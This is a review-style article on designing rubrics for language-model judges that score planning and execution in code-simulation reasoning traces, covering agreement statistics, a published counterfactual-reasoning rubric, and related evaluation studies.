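# Grading the planning and execution of code-simulation reasoning with a language model: rubric design and reliability

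## Code simulation, judges and rubrics: the background

Code simulation is the task of predicting what a program does on a given input by reasoning through it, without running it. Programmers do this when they read code and track the variables on paper. Researchers give the task to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, because a computer can check the result exactly. The model usually writes out its steps, called a reasoning trace, before it answers.

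People can grade traces, but this is slow and somewhat expensive. Researchers have therefore begun to give traces to a second language model, the judge, along with a rubric of written criteria and score levels. The rubrics discussed here have two scores: a planning score for the trace's strategy, and an execution score for how correctly the trace carries out its simulation steps and arithmetic.

### Simulating a program

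Take three lines of Python:

```
total = 0
for n in [1, 2, 3]:
    total = total + n
```

The first line sets `total` to 0. The loop then adds 1, 2 and 3 in turn, so `total` passes through 1 and 3 and ends at 6. An interpreter, the software that runs Python, gives this answer immediately. With a little extra code, it also records the values of all variables after each step, which are the program states. Few other reasoning tasks have such a complete answer key. A grader still has to decide which traces are acceptable, because a trace that adds 1 + 2 + 3 in a single line skips two states without making a mistake.

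*Code Simulation as a Proxy for High-order Tasks in Large Language Models* (La Malfa, Weinhuber and colleagues, 2025) tests whether skill at code simulation goes along with skill at other reasoning. It uses five pairs of tasks, each with a code version and an everyday version. In the simplest pair, the code adds and subtracts variables line by line, while the story has people handing goods to one another. The other pairs hide the relevant steps among irrelevant ones, run several calculations side by side, repeat a calculation in nested loops, or sort a list (in the story, find the k-th heaviest object). GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B attempted three runs of 30 programs for each benchmark. Scores on the two versions mostly rose and fell together, and the paper concludes that code can often stand in for hand-written problems and is much easier to generate. Sorting fitted this pattern less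 well, because GPT-4 and GPT-4o found the code version unexpectedly easier on the harder instances. The result covers only everyday problems that restate an algorithm, and the models are old.

A model that could predict the outcome of code would also save much of the work of running it at scale, which requires set-up, installed dependencies and sometimes hours of computing. Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, recorded line-by-line executions of Python functions, had a language model turn the records into plain-language explanations, and trained other models on the result. A model with 7 billion parameters improved its score from 48.5% to 75.5% on CruxEval, a benchmark of short functions whose output the model must predict.

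### Why the final answer is not enough

La Malfa and colleagues score a model by the usual measure, accuracy, which is the share of programs p on which the model's answer equals the interpreter's output, Ω(p). Suppose two models simulate the three-line program above.

- The first writes that the loop multiplies the numbers together, works out 1 × 2 × 3, and answers 6.
- The second writes that the loop adds each number to a running total, gets 0 + 1 = 1 and 1 + 2 = 3, then writes 3 + 3 = 7, and answers 7.

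Scored on accuracy, the first model gets full marks and the second gets none. But the first model's method is wrong, and on the list [2, 3, 4] it would produce 24 where the program produces 9. The second model used the right method and made one arithmetic slip. La Malfa and colleagues also measure how far an answer is from the correct one, but this helps only a little, since one early slip in a long loop can grow into a large error.

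Real traces show both patterns. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, describe a function that starts with the set {1} and keeps adding numbers while the set has fewer than n members. With n = 1, the loop should never run, because the set already has one member, and the function returns 1. The model Qwen2.5-Coder wrote that the loop would run once, then added 2 to the set and answered 3. Most of what it wrote after the false step follows from that step.

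Experts in the same study also looked for the opposite pattern, flawed reasoning that leads to a correct prediction. They read every trace that had led to a correct prediction on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, and labelled each one three times without knowing which model had written it. The reasoning was flawed for 55.1% of the correct answers from Llama 3.2, a small open model, and for only 0.2% of those from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. The two strong models were released after the benchmark and may have been trained on it, so the low figure may not hold for unfamiliar programs.

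Models still make errors on harder tests. Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, gave models 400 cases drawn from 371 Python and C++ programs, with no tools. The best setting, GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning, correctly predicted 93.0% of final outputs on the shorter inputs and 77.0% on the longer ones. It correctly predicted the values of certain variables inside a loop or just after it 65.5% and 63.5% of the time. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *CoRE*, call correct outputs with wrong intermediate states "superficial execution". Without written reasoning, GPT-5 scored 84.62 on their strict measure of output prediction and 18.96 on questions about intermediate states. With written reasoning, the second score rose to 64.93. Both benchmarks ask about states and outputs separately, so their results make it likely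 that many correct answers rest on poor simulation but don't show this for any particular trace.

Some of these right answers come from recognising a familiar algorithm. La Malfa and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-Turbo, given a long list and a well-known sorting routine, often stopped simulating and wrote out the sorted list, which they call a "lazy execution regime". They also paired classic algorithms with slight variants, such as the Fibonacci sequence with the less familiar Padovan sequence, and accuracy dropped significantly on the variants. A rubric has to specify how to score this shortcut, because recognising a sorting routine is an excellent strategy when the code is that routine but a serious planning error when someone has reversed one comparison.

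Testing the parts of code simulation separately predates these studies. *Reasoning Runtime Behavior of a Program with LLM* (2024) sets four tasks: predicting whether a statement runs, what value and type a variable has, which statement comes next, and what the program outputs. A model can predict the next statement correctly and still be wrong about the variable that determines it. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) sorts the mistakes in models' reasoning traces into nine categories.

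### What a judge receives and returns

In their review of software engineering, He, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Code to Courtroom*, define a judge as a function with four inputs and three outputs:

E(T, C, X, R) → (Y, E, F)

T is the type of evaluation, which can be scoring one item alone, comparing two, or ranking several. C is the criteria, X is the item, and R is an optional reference, such as a known correct solution. The judge returns a result Y and, if asked, an explanation and feedback for improvement. The letter E denotes both the function and the explanation. In code simulation, X is the program, its input and the trace; C is the rubric; R, if present, is the interpreter's answer and perhaps the program states; and Y is a pair of scores.

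He and colleagues found 42 studies of judges in software engineering, one from 2023, 15 from 2024 and 26 from roughly the first eight months of 2025. Of these, 27 had judges grade generated code, most often for correctness. Others had them grade code summaries, bug reports, software requirements, commit messages and patches. The review does not list reasoning traces among the graded items, so its findings apply only partly to grading them. It also cites Crupi and colleagues, who found that even GPT-4-turbo frequently misjudged whether code was correct.

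One way rubrics differ is in whether the judge gives a single overall score or a score for each criterion. If both traces of the three-line program received a single score of 3 out of 5, a reader could not tell the misunderstanding from the slip. Lubos and colleagues, one of the groups in the review, instead had a judge check software requirements against nine separate qualities. Separate scores distinguish faults only if the judge assesses each criterion independently. When a judgement on one criterion influences the score for another, psychologists call it a halo effect.

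Rubrics also differ in whether they use a graded scale or a list of yes/no items. A graded scale usually has anchors, which describe what earns a particular score; the next section discusses a published rubric with a 1-to-5 scale. For the three-line program, the yes/no items might be whether the trace describes the loop as adding and whether it gives `total` as 3 after the second pass. Each item is easy to verify, but a plain count treats a trivial omission the same as a fatal one. Xie and colleagues, also in the review, met this problem when judging answers to questions about technical documentation. They told the judge to separate critical facts from supporting and trivial ones, and alignment with human graders improved by 6% on average.

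Finally, the judge may or may not see a reference answer. Without one, it has to simulate the program itself to grade the trace, and it can make the same mistake as the trace. According to He and colleagues, when Findeis and colleagues let a judge run code while comparing Python solutions, its agreement with the truth rose from below 42% to about 72%. But a judge that sees 6 both in the answer key and at the end of the trace may pass the multiplication without checking it.

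### Reliability and validity

A score is reliable if the same judge on another occasion, or another competent grader, would give the trace the same score. It is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. A score can be reliable without being valid. For example, a judge that gives every trace a 4 is perfectly repeatable, but its scores provide no information about the traces.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) breaks validity into two testable conditions. The verdict should stay the same after an edit that does not affect the measured quality, and change after a minimal edit that does. Rewording a trace, for example, should not affect its execution score, but replacing a correct 3 with a 4 should lower it. The paper compared seven judges at settings where they were at least 90% stable under harmless edits. Average stability at those settings was 0.945, and responsiveness to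 real changes was 0.319. The changes concerned how much a claim covers and how firmly it is stated, which differ from arithmetic in a loop, but a judge that passes a repeatability check could also miss real changes in traces. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) argues for testing both properties in the context where the judge will be used. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also treats a judge's quality as more than one accuracy figure, and includes robustness to bias and the independence of different judges' errors among the things to measure.

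Statisticians distinguish agreement from reliability. In *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability*, Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2024) reserve "agreement" for how close two sets of scores are, and "reliability" for how well the scores distinguish between items in a particular population despite error. The distinction matters for the three statistics that most studies of judges report.

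### Measuring agreement

Suppose a human and a judge give execution scores to five traces.

| Trace | Human | Judge | Difference | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

**Exact agreement** is the share of traces with identical scores, here 3 out of 5, or 60%. It counts a one-point gap the same as a four-point gap, and it doesn't correct for agreement by chance.

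**Weighted kappa** deals with both. It weights each disagreement by its size and compares the total with what chance would produce:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

With quadratic weights, the observed disagreement is the average squared difference, 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4. The disagreement expected by chance is the average squared difference over all 25 pairings of a human score with a judge score, which is 3.6, so κ = 1 − 0.4/3.6 = 0.89. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With linear weights, which use the plain difference, the same table gives 0.74. Unweighted kappa, which counts every disagreement equally, gives 0.50.

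**Krippendorff's alpha** has the same form, one minus observed over expected disagreement, but it pools all graders' scores to calculate expected disagreement. The average squared difference between any two of the ten scores in the table is 3.91, so alpha is 1 − 0.4/3.91 = 0.90. Alpha works with any number of graders and with missing scores. Hughes (2021), in *krippendorffsalpha*, lists the distance functions for different kinds of scale. The squared difference suits a 1-to-5 scale if one assumes that the steps are equally large, which for grades is a convention.

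So five pairs of scores yield values from 0.50 to 0.90, depending on the statistic. Vanbelle and colleagues criticize researchers for often reading such values against fixed thresholds without considering which coefficient produced them. Small samples also make the estimates imprecise. In Hughes's example, four graders classify twelve items, and alpha is 0.74 with a 95% interval from 0.46 to 1.00. Removing a single item, on which all four graders differed, raises alpha to 0.86.

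The direction of the errors also needs checking. In the table, the judge never scores below the human and averages 3.4 against the human's 3.0. A consistent tendency like this is called the judge's severity or, in this case, leniency. Correlation does not detect it, because a judge that always scored one point above the human would rank the traces exactly as the human does without ever giving the same score.

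Quadratic kappa also depends on how much the traces vary in quality. If the human now gives 5, 5, 5, 4, 5 and the judge gives 5, 5, 4, 5, 5, exact agreement is still 60% and the average squared difference is still 0.4. But because nearly every score is a 5, chance alone would produce a disagreement of only 0.32, and kappa falls from 0.89 to −0.25. The two graders' scores are as close as before, but they no longer reliably separate better traces from worse ones. Strong models produce mostly good traces like these on easy programs, so a study of whether a judge notices errors has to include enough traces that contain them.

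## A published rubric that scores planning and execution from 1 to 5

Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) published a rubric in *Executable Counterfactuals* that scores each trace from 1 to 5 on planning and separately on execution. They wrote it to study a harder form of code simulation, in which the model has to infer one of the program's inputs. The paper later appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

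### Programs with a hidden variable

The following function is one of the paper's examples, with shorter names:

```
def f(x):
    r = random.randint(2, 8)
    if x > 15:
        if r < 5:
            result = x + r
        else:
            result = r * x
    else:
        result = r - x
    return result
```

The prompt contains the code and the result of one call, but not the value of `r`, a hidden variable. For example, if the function returned 19 for `x = 16`, the model has to work out what it would have returned for `x = 10` with the same `r`.

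Since 16 is greater than 15, the output was either 16 + r or 16 × r. No whole number times 16 gives 19, so 16 + r = 19 and r = 3, which is below 5 as that branch requires. For x = 10, the function returns r − x, so the answer is 3 − 10 = −7.

A counterfactual question asks what would have happened had one thing been different. Vashishtha and colleagues divide the reasoning it requires into three steps, which they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl: inferring the hidden facts from what happened (abduction, r = 3), changing one thing and keeping the rest (intervention, x becomes 10 and r stays 3), and computing the new result (prediction). If the question reveals r, abduction is unnecessary and the task is ordinary code simulation. Vashishtha and colleagues call this the interventional version. They made one for each of their test sets so they could compare the same programs with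 and without the hidden variable.

They argue that many earlier tests of counterfactual reasoning leave out abduction. In one of these tests, a model has to add 27 and 62 in base 9 instead of base 10. The answer changes from 89 to 100, but the model only has to apply a different rule and doesn't have to infer anything.

The hidden variable makes both code problems and word problems much harder. In one of the paper's word problems, an office orders 6 catering trays at $68 each, with a 14% discount on the trays and an unstated service fee per tray. The total is $353.88, and the question is what 11 trays would cost. The fee is $0.50 per tray, so 11 trays cost $648.78. GPT-4o solved 68.6% of such problems, and 93.1% when the text stated the hidden amount.

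The judge graded traces from four sets of programs:

| Test set | Programs | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| If_else | Short, with at most one level of nested conditions | 500 |
| If_else-long | Longer, with deeper nesting | 480 |
| While | Built around while loops | 480 |
| Multi_r | Three hidden variables and simple for loops | 575 |

To produce the programs, the authors had Claude-4-Sonnet draft templates with blanks for whole blocks of code, operators and numbers, and checked the drafts by hand. They then filled the blanks in different ways to create many distinct functions. They trained models only on If_else programs, so the other three sets test whether a model can apply what it learned to unfamiliar programs.

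Some questions have more than one correct answer. The training functions end in a remainder operation so that several values of r can produce the same output. When x is at least 9, one printed function returns the remainder when 7(x + r) − r is divided by 18. If r is between 1 and 9 and x = 10 gave 16, r could be 3, 6 or 9. For x = 5, where the function follows other branches, these values of r give outputs of 17, 0 and 9, and a complete answer lists all three outputs.

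The paper therefore reports two measures of accuracy. Exact match gives credit only for the complete set. F1 gives partial credit by combining the share of the model's answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that the model found. A model that answers only 17 gets an exact match of 0 and an F1 of 50%.

### Three ways of failing

GPT-4o gave the complete set of answers for 25.6% of the If_else questions and 4.4% of the While questions. The authors read traces and described three typical failures. Their examples appear to come from one program that has an inner loop and returned 120 for x = 15.

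- Brute-force enumeration: the trace tries r = 0, r = 1, r = 2 and so on, works through the loop each time, and looks for a value that gives 120.
- Arbitrary assumption: the trace sets r = 3 because the problem "otherwise would be too complex to solve", and computes an output of 36 for x = 12. The same arithmetic with x = 15 gives 45, so a quick check against the observed 120 would have ruled the assumption out.
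- Unnecessary case-splitting: the trace separates r ≤ 0 from r > 0, then compares 2r + 1 with 5r, then considers each possible remainder of 2r + 1 after division by 3, and keeps branching.

These failures differ a lot in seriousness. Enumeration often finds the right answer on small problems, while an arbitrary assumption can be right only by luck. Case-splitting is sometimes unavoidable, as in the f(16) = 19 example, where a careful solver has to consider both 16 + r and 16 × r. It counts as a failure only when the problem does not require it, so a judge has to decide whether each split was necessary.

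### The wording of the rubric

The planning criterion describes three of the five levels. In paraphrase:

| Planning score | What earns it |
|---|---|
| 5 | The trace works backward, using an equation based on the code path that produced the observed output to find the hidden value or values. It then works forward, computing the new output from those values and the new input. |
| 4 | No description |
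| 3 | The trace shows awareness of this plan but does not follow it faithfully or decisively. For example, it doubts that the problem is solvable without r, or falls back on enumeration. |
| 2 | No description |
| 1 | The trace does not follow the plan at all. For example, it starts with brute-force enumeration instead of using the observed input and output to determine r "smartly". |

Some text copies of the prompt mix up x and r in these anchors, so anyone who reuses the prompt should check that it names the hidden variable correctly.

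Execution has no anchors. The judge considers whether the trace follows the program's paths and does the calculations faithfully and correctly, and gives a lower score for more mistakes. The prompt doesn't specify how many mistakes separate a 4 from a 3, whether an error that ruins the answer counts for more than a harmless one, or whether two mistakes in ten steps are worse than two in a hundred. A later section covers experiments on scoring without anchors.

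The judge receives the question, the correct answer or answers, and the trace, but not the value of r or the program states. It therefore has a reference only for the final answer.

The judge returns four items in one reply, in this order: the planning score, an explanation of that score, the execution score, and an explanation of that score. In the planning explanation, the judge has to describe the trace's strategy before justifying the score. This helps anyone checking the scores spot contradictions, such as a planning score of 1 for a strategy described as solving an equation. But because a language model writes its reply from left to right, the judge has already scored planning when it scores execution, so the first score could influence the second (a halo effect).

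The paper cites *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) as its precedent for using o4-mini as a judge, but o4-mini had a narrower job there. *OMEGA* studied how models fail on mathematics problems of increasing difficulty. One analysis used traces in which DeepSeek-R1 gave a wrong answer for the rank of a matrix, a problem with a mostly fixed method of solution. Sun, Hu and colleagues split each trace at its line breaks. o4-mini then labelled each piece as a conjecture about the answer, a computation or something else, and checked the arithmetic in the computations.

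Computation made up about 65% of the text at the easiest level and less than 40% at the hardest, while guesses made up a growing share of the rest. When DeepSeek-R1 did compute, it made fewer errors at the harder levels. Sun and colleagues concluded that arithmetic errors alone did not explain the fall in accuracy, because the model also became less likely to do the calculations.

That conclusion is a good reason to score strategy and calculation separately, but it is much weaker evidence that o4-mini can give a sound 1-to-5 rating. A person can verify a label such as "computation, correct" in seconds because it applies to one line. A planning score of 3 sums up a trace that may run to thousands of words, so two careful readers could disagree about it without either being wrong.

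### Three traces for the same question

The table shows scores for three traces on the question about f(10), given that f(16) = 19. These scores follow from the rubric's wording and do not come from o4-mini.

| Trace | Answer | Correct? | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves 16 + r = 19, rules out 16 × r = 19, and computes 3 − 10 = −7 | −7 | Yes | 5 | 5 |
| Solves for r in the same way, then writes 3 − 10 = 7 | 7 | No | 5 | Below 5 |
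| Tries every r from 2 to 8, finds that only r = 3 gives 19, and computes 3 − 10 = −7 | −7 | Yes | 1 | 5 |

The trace with the sign error keeps its full planning score despite the wrong answer. Its execution score should fall, but it is unclear how far. It could be a 3 because one of the trace's very few calculations is wrong, or a 4 because there is only one mistake.

The enumerating trace raises a more serious problem. It makes no errors and reaches the right answer, but it gets the lowest planning score because the level-1 anchor uses enumeration as its example. The code limits r to whole numbers from 2 to 8, so checking all seven values can't miss a solution. The trace works out f(16) for each value and gets 18, 19, 20, 80, 96, 112 and 128. Only r = 3 matches the observation.

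A judge could perhaps avoid this by arguing that the trace uses the observed 19 to determine r. But the enumeration the authors present as a typical failure also tests each value against the observed output, so they evidently meant to include traces like this one.

Suppose a fourth trace assumes r = 3 "for simplicity", with no justification, and computes −7. Assuming r = 5 would have given −5, so the trace is right only by luck. It gets a 1 for planning and a 5 for execution, the same scores as the trace that searched exhaustively.

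### Quality or conformity

Based on the rubric's wording alone, the planning score mostly measures how closely a strategy matches the one the authors had in mind, rather than how good the strategy is. The level-5 anchor describes working backward and then forward as "a perfect plan for all such counterfactual questions", and the lower anchors describe departures from that plan.

The paper tests whether models have the three skills in Pearl's account and apply them in order, using programs designed to require all three. It treats enumeration and arbitrary assumptions as ways to evade true counterfactual reasoning. Its larger aim is to improve reasoning in fields such as medicine and science, where hidden facts are rarely limited to a few possible values, like the seven whole numbers in the example. If r could be any number up to a million, solving 16 + r = 19 would still take one line, but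 trying each value would be impractical. A trace that solves the equation therefore shows a skill that carries over to larger problems.

But enumeration does include abduction as the paper defines it, which is inferring the hidden variable from the observation. The enumerating trace infers r = 3 from the output 19, changes x to 10 while keeping r, and predicts −7, so it includes all three of Pearl's steps in order. The anchors reward one way of doing the first step, so they are narrower than the skill the rubric was meant to measure.

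The preferred plan is also less universal than the anchor implies. The paper prints this While program, again with shorter names here:

```
def g(x, r):
    a = 0
    b = 0
    i = 0
    while i < x:
        a += r + i
        b += i * 2
        if a > b:
            a -= 5
        i += 1
    return (a + b) // 5
```

For x = 10 the function returned 36, and the question is what it would have returned for x = 8. Over ten passes, `i` adds up to 45, so `b` ends at 90 and `a` ends at 10r + 45 − 5k, where k is the number of passes in which the program subtracts 5. The output is therefore

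(10r + 135 − 5k) ÷ 5 = 2r + 27 − k

Setting this equal to 36 gives 2r − k = 9. The equation does not determine r, because k also depends on r and has to be found by following the loop. But k is a whole number between 0 and 10, and 9 + k has to be even, so r must be 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9. A solver can then simulate the loop for these five values. Only r = 9 satisfies the equation, with the program subtracting 5 in exactly nine passes. The answer for x = 8 is 23.

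This is a good solution that combines an equation with enumeration. A judge could give it a 5 because it works backward from the observation, or a 3 because it "resorts to brute-force enumeration", in the words of the level-3 anchor. The example also gives a reason for scoring working backward above enumeration. The code of `g` gives no range for r, so trying 0, 1, 2 and so on, and stopping at 9 because it matches, does not rule out a larger match, but solving the equation does.

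A fairer set of anchors might therefore score a strategy on whether it is certain to find every valid value of r, and perhaps on whether it does so with reasonable effort. Enumerating seven known possibilities would then score well, enumerating without a limit would score lower, and assuming a value would score lowest. The existing anchors suit the paper's narrower question of whether a model uses the backward-then-forward method, and anyone who reports the results should describe the planning score as a measure of that.

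The planning criterion also does not carry over directly to ordinary code simulation. If the program has no hidden variable, as in the three-line loop that adds 1, 2 and 3, there is nothing to solve backward for, so the anchors don't apply. The execution criterion applies unchanged, and the paper describes execution as a general skill that is not specific to counterfactual questions.

### What the scores showed

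The paper discusses scores for Qwen2.5, a family of open models. It compares models of different sizes, and the smaller ones (1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters) were trained in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they learned to imitate a stronger model's traces on 5,500 If_else questions. In reinforcement learning, they made their own attempts and received a reward that depended only on whether their final answers exactly matched the correct set.

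The paper's exact-match figures, in percent, are useful for checking what the judge's scores seem to show:

| Model | If_else | If_else-long | Multi_r | While |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.9 | 28.2 | 17.9 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 17.2 | 29.9 | 34.8 | 6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20.3 | 32.8 | 37.0 | 9.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 59.0 | 41.7 | 23.3 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement learning | 67.8 | 58.3 | 36.3 | 8.1 |
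| o4-mini, the judge | 76.2 | 90.2 | 42.3 | 74.4 |

Execution scores rose with model size on all four test sets, but planning scores did not. The 7B model scored higher on planning than the 32B model on three of the four sets, and higher than the 72B model on If_else-long and While. The paper concludes that general training at larger scale improves accuracy without teaching the backward-then-forward strategy.

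This finding depends heavily on how the rubric scores enumeration. Accuracy rose with size on every set, and on Multi_r it nearly doubled between 7B and 32B. Better calculation may explain the whole increase. But the larger models may also have enumerated more often because they could carry out a long search without losing track, in which case their planning scores would fall even though their choice of strategy had become more practical. The paper does not report how often models of each size enumerated, which would help to distinguish these explanations. The result supports the claim that larger models did not use the preferred method more, but leaves open whether they chose worse methods.

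**Fine-tuned models planned worse on unfamiliar programs.** Their planning scores dropped substantially outside the If_else programs they had trained on. The authors also read some of the traces and found that on harder questions these models went back to enumeration, arbitrary assumptions and needless case-splitting. This agrees with the judge's scores, so the finding has better support than the one about size, although the paper does not say how many traces the authors read.

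After fine-tuning, the 7B model was less accurate than before on While but more accurate on If_else-long and Multi_r. So lower planning scores than on the familiar programs did not always come with lower accuracy than before training. The way the authors selected the training traces may have contributed to the drop in planning scores. They sampled up to eight attempts per question and stopped at the first correct final answer, without checking how the trace had reached it, so some of the solutions the models learned to imitate may have used enumeration.

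Models trained with reinforcement learning had the highest planning scores on all four test sets, but their execution scores fell sharply on Multi_r, which has several hidden variables, and While, which has loops. The authors conclude that calculation errors made while following a correct strategy had become a major source of failure.

The planning half of this result is fairly persuasive. The training rewarded correct answers and ignored the reasoning, so it did not encourage traces that merely looked well planned to a judge. However, the reinforcement learning limited responses to 2,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and a long enumeration is more likely to hit that limit than a short equation. The models may therefore have learned the preferred strategy for its brevity as well as its soundness.

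The execution score is harder to interpret, because the rubric deducts for mistakes without adjusting for the length of the trace. Suppose a model gets 1% of its steps wrong. A trace of 10 steps will contain 0.1 mistakes on average, and a trace of 200 steps will contain 2. The longer trace gets a lower execution score even though the error rate is the same. Programs with loops need more steps, so some of the fall in execution scores may come from length alone. Sun and colleagues avoided this problem by checking each computation separately. They found that accuracy per step rose on harder problems even as final accuracy fell.

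It can also be unclear which score a mistake should lower. For example, a trace of the function `g` might derive 2r − k = 9 but then set k = 10, on the wrong assumption that the program subtracts 5 in every pass. This would require r to be 9.5. One judge might call this a misreading of the loop and lower the execution score. Another might lower the planning score on the grounds that the trace never had a workable way to find r. Such cases are rare in short programs with simple conditions but common in loops, where the paper reports the largest difference between the two scores.

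### How well could o4-mini judge these traces?

The four test sets contain 2,035 questions, and each model answered each question three times, producing 6,105 traces per model. At three minutes per trace, one person would need about 300 hours to grade a single model, so the case for an automatic judge is strong. A few hundred traces would have been enough to compare the judge with human graders, but the paper reports no such comparison. It also does not report having the judge score the same traces twice. The general patterns in the scores may well be real, but the paper does not show how often o4-mini's scores were right or repeatable.

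The judge, o4-mini, was grading solutions to many problems that it could not have solved itself. It got every answer right on 74.4% of the While questions but only 42.3% of the Multi_r questions. On Multi_r it did worse than two of the other models tested, Claude-4-Sonnet (58.8%) and a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output (47.9%).

This is less damaging than it sounds, for two reasons. First, checking a solution is usually easier than finding one, and the judge had the correct answers. Second, o4-mini was nearly perfect on the interventional versions of the coding tasks, in which the question reveals r. Once a trace has settled on a value of r, checking the rest of its work is an interventional task, which o4-mini could probably do well. But o4-mini was weak at finding the hidden values, so it may not have reliably noticed when a trace inferred the wrong values or missed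 some.

The answer key helps the judge notice missed values only if they change the answer, and it can hide wrong values. In the remainder example above, x = 10 gave 16, the possible values of r were 3, 6 and 9, and the correct answers for x = 5 were 17, 0 and 9. Suppose a trace miscalculates and concludes that r could be 3, 4 or 5. For x = 5, these values also give 17, 0 and 9, so the trace matches the key exactly even though two of its three values of r are wrong. To notice the error, the judge would have to put r = 4 back into the observed call and see that it gives 4 instead of 16.

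## Other ways to separate the plan from its execution

Vashishtha and colleagues had one judge score the plan and its execution in a single reply, so one score could influence the other. Other researchers have hidden the execution from the judge, measured how much a plan helps another model, given the plan to a real interpreter, or graded execution only when the plan was sound. Most of them studied agents or mathematics problems. Code simulation is harder to divide this way because models often plan and calculate in the same passage.

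### Hiding the execution from the judge

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) studied language-model agents, which act step by step in an environment such as a website. The tasks included household chores in the text-based game ALFWorld, web browsing, and repairs to real software from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

A judge scored the agents' plans from 0 to 3. The judge's input contained the goal, the available tools and the initial plan, but none of the agent's actions or their results. A 3 requires a feasible, efficient plan with every necessary step, and a 2 allows minor faults. A 1 means that gaps or unsupported assumptions could prevent success, and a 0 means that the plan cannot work or does not address the goal. If the judge finds no plan, it must report that and may not reconstruct one from later actions.

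In a separate call, the judge scored plan adherence, which is how fully the agent's actions completed the plan. For this score, it saw the actions but had to ignore whether the plan was good and whether the task succeeded. Adherence is different from correct execution. If a trace's plan is to try every r from 2 to 8, and it tries them all but makes three arithmetic errors, it still adheres to the plan completely.

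Oota and colleagues also avoided having any model judge its own work. Gemma-4-26B judged the agents built on DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.6, and DeepSeek-V4 judged those built on Gemma. They kept the two judges' scores separate because one judge might be stricter.

Plan quality had little to do with success. These are the ALFWorld results for DeepSeek-V4:

| How the agent used its plan | Plan quality (0–3) | Tasks completed |
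|---|---|---|
| Received the plan as text and acted freely | 2.84 | 48% |
| Followed a fixed plan | 2.75 | 55% |
| Revised the plan as it went | 2.84 | 64% |
| Split the plan into subgoals for separate workers | 2.72 | 85% |
| Tried several plans and kept the best attempt | 2.53 | 91% |

For individual tasks, the correlation between plan quality and success was never stronger than 0.181. Plans may still matter. Across the two models with published scores, nine of the ten average plan scores were 2.44 or higher, which left little variation to correlate with success, and the most successful method had several attempts at each task. But that method ranked last by plan score.

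The published adherence results are the share of planned steps that agents completed within a fixed budget, not the judge's 0-to-3 scores. On ALFWorld, agents completed 79–85% of the steps in plans with subgoals and all the steps in plans they revised along the way. The second figure is weaker evidence of adherence than it seems, because the judge assesses adherence to the revised plan instead of the original. On SWE-bench Verified, agents completed only 16% and 27% of the steps in plans with subgoals.

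A rule-based program also checked whether agents that received the plan as text carried out its steps in order. On three of the four benchmarks, they did so in 12% to 45% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark, and less often when plans were longer. Two people reviewed 100 of these runs and agreed on 71%, with a kappa of only 0.35. So it can be hard to tell whether an agent followed its plan even when the plan is written down.

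Often there is no written plan to grade. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the rubric that Oota and colleagues adapted. It left out the judges for plan quality and plan adherence when evaluating a coding agent that did not state its plans.

A researcher could ask the model for a plan before it simulates the program. For the question about f(10), given that f(16) = 19, the plan might be "use the observed output to find r, then compute the new output". A judge that saw only this plan could not mark it down for a later sign error. But the plan fits both solving an equation and trying all seven values, so the judge could not tell these strategies apart.

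A solver can't always give a more detailed plan in advance. In the While program g from the previous section, a solver derives 2r − k = 9 before learning that only five values of r are possible, so some of the plan depends on the calculation. Asking for a plan may also change how the model solves the problem, in which case the score would not apply to its usual traces.

### Measuring how much a trace helps another model

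Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, scored reasoning partly by its usefulness. In their method, TraceLift, one model (the planner) writes the reasoning and a second model (the executor) uses it to produce the final code or answer. Only the planner learns during training. Its reward is

reward = 0.5 × V + 0.5 × Q × U

V is the test result for the executor's answer, for example 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Q is a rubric score for the trace, from 0 to 1. U, the uplift, is the executor's success rate with the trace minus its success rate without it. In the main experiments, the executor makes three attempts in each condition.

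Suppose the executor solves a problem in one of three attempts without the trace and in every attempt with it. The uplift is 2/3, and if Q is 0.9, the reward is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.8. If the executor succeeds every time with or without the trace, the uplift is 0 and the reward is 0.5, however good or bad the reasoning. This may be acceptable in training, but it makes the reward a poor grade for traces on easy programs.

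Q comes from a model trained to imitate a judge's scores. For code, the judge scored five criteria from 0 to 10: understanding of the task, plan quality, coherence of the steps, support for the final code, and not simply giving the code away. The mathematics version has separate criteria for solution strategy and correct calculation, which are close to planning and execution. TraceLift combines all five scores into the single number Q before computing the reward, so the reward no longer separates them.

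For code simulation, the training data are perhaps more useful than the reward. Han and colleagues took 3,000 programming problems and 3,000 grade-school mathematics problems, each with a good trace, and had a language model insert errors into copies of the trace. The seven types of code error include a wrong algorithm, a missing edge case and an off-by-one mistake. The mathematics errors include an arithmetic slip, a wrong operation and a premature answer. Because the type of error is known, traces like these could show whether a judge scores planning and execution separately. For example, an arithmetic slip should lower the execution score but not the planning score. Han and colleagues used the traces for training and did not run this test.

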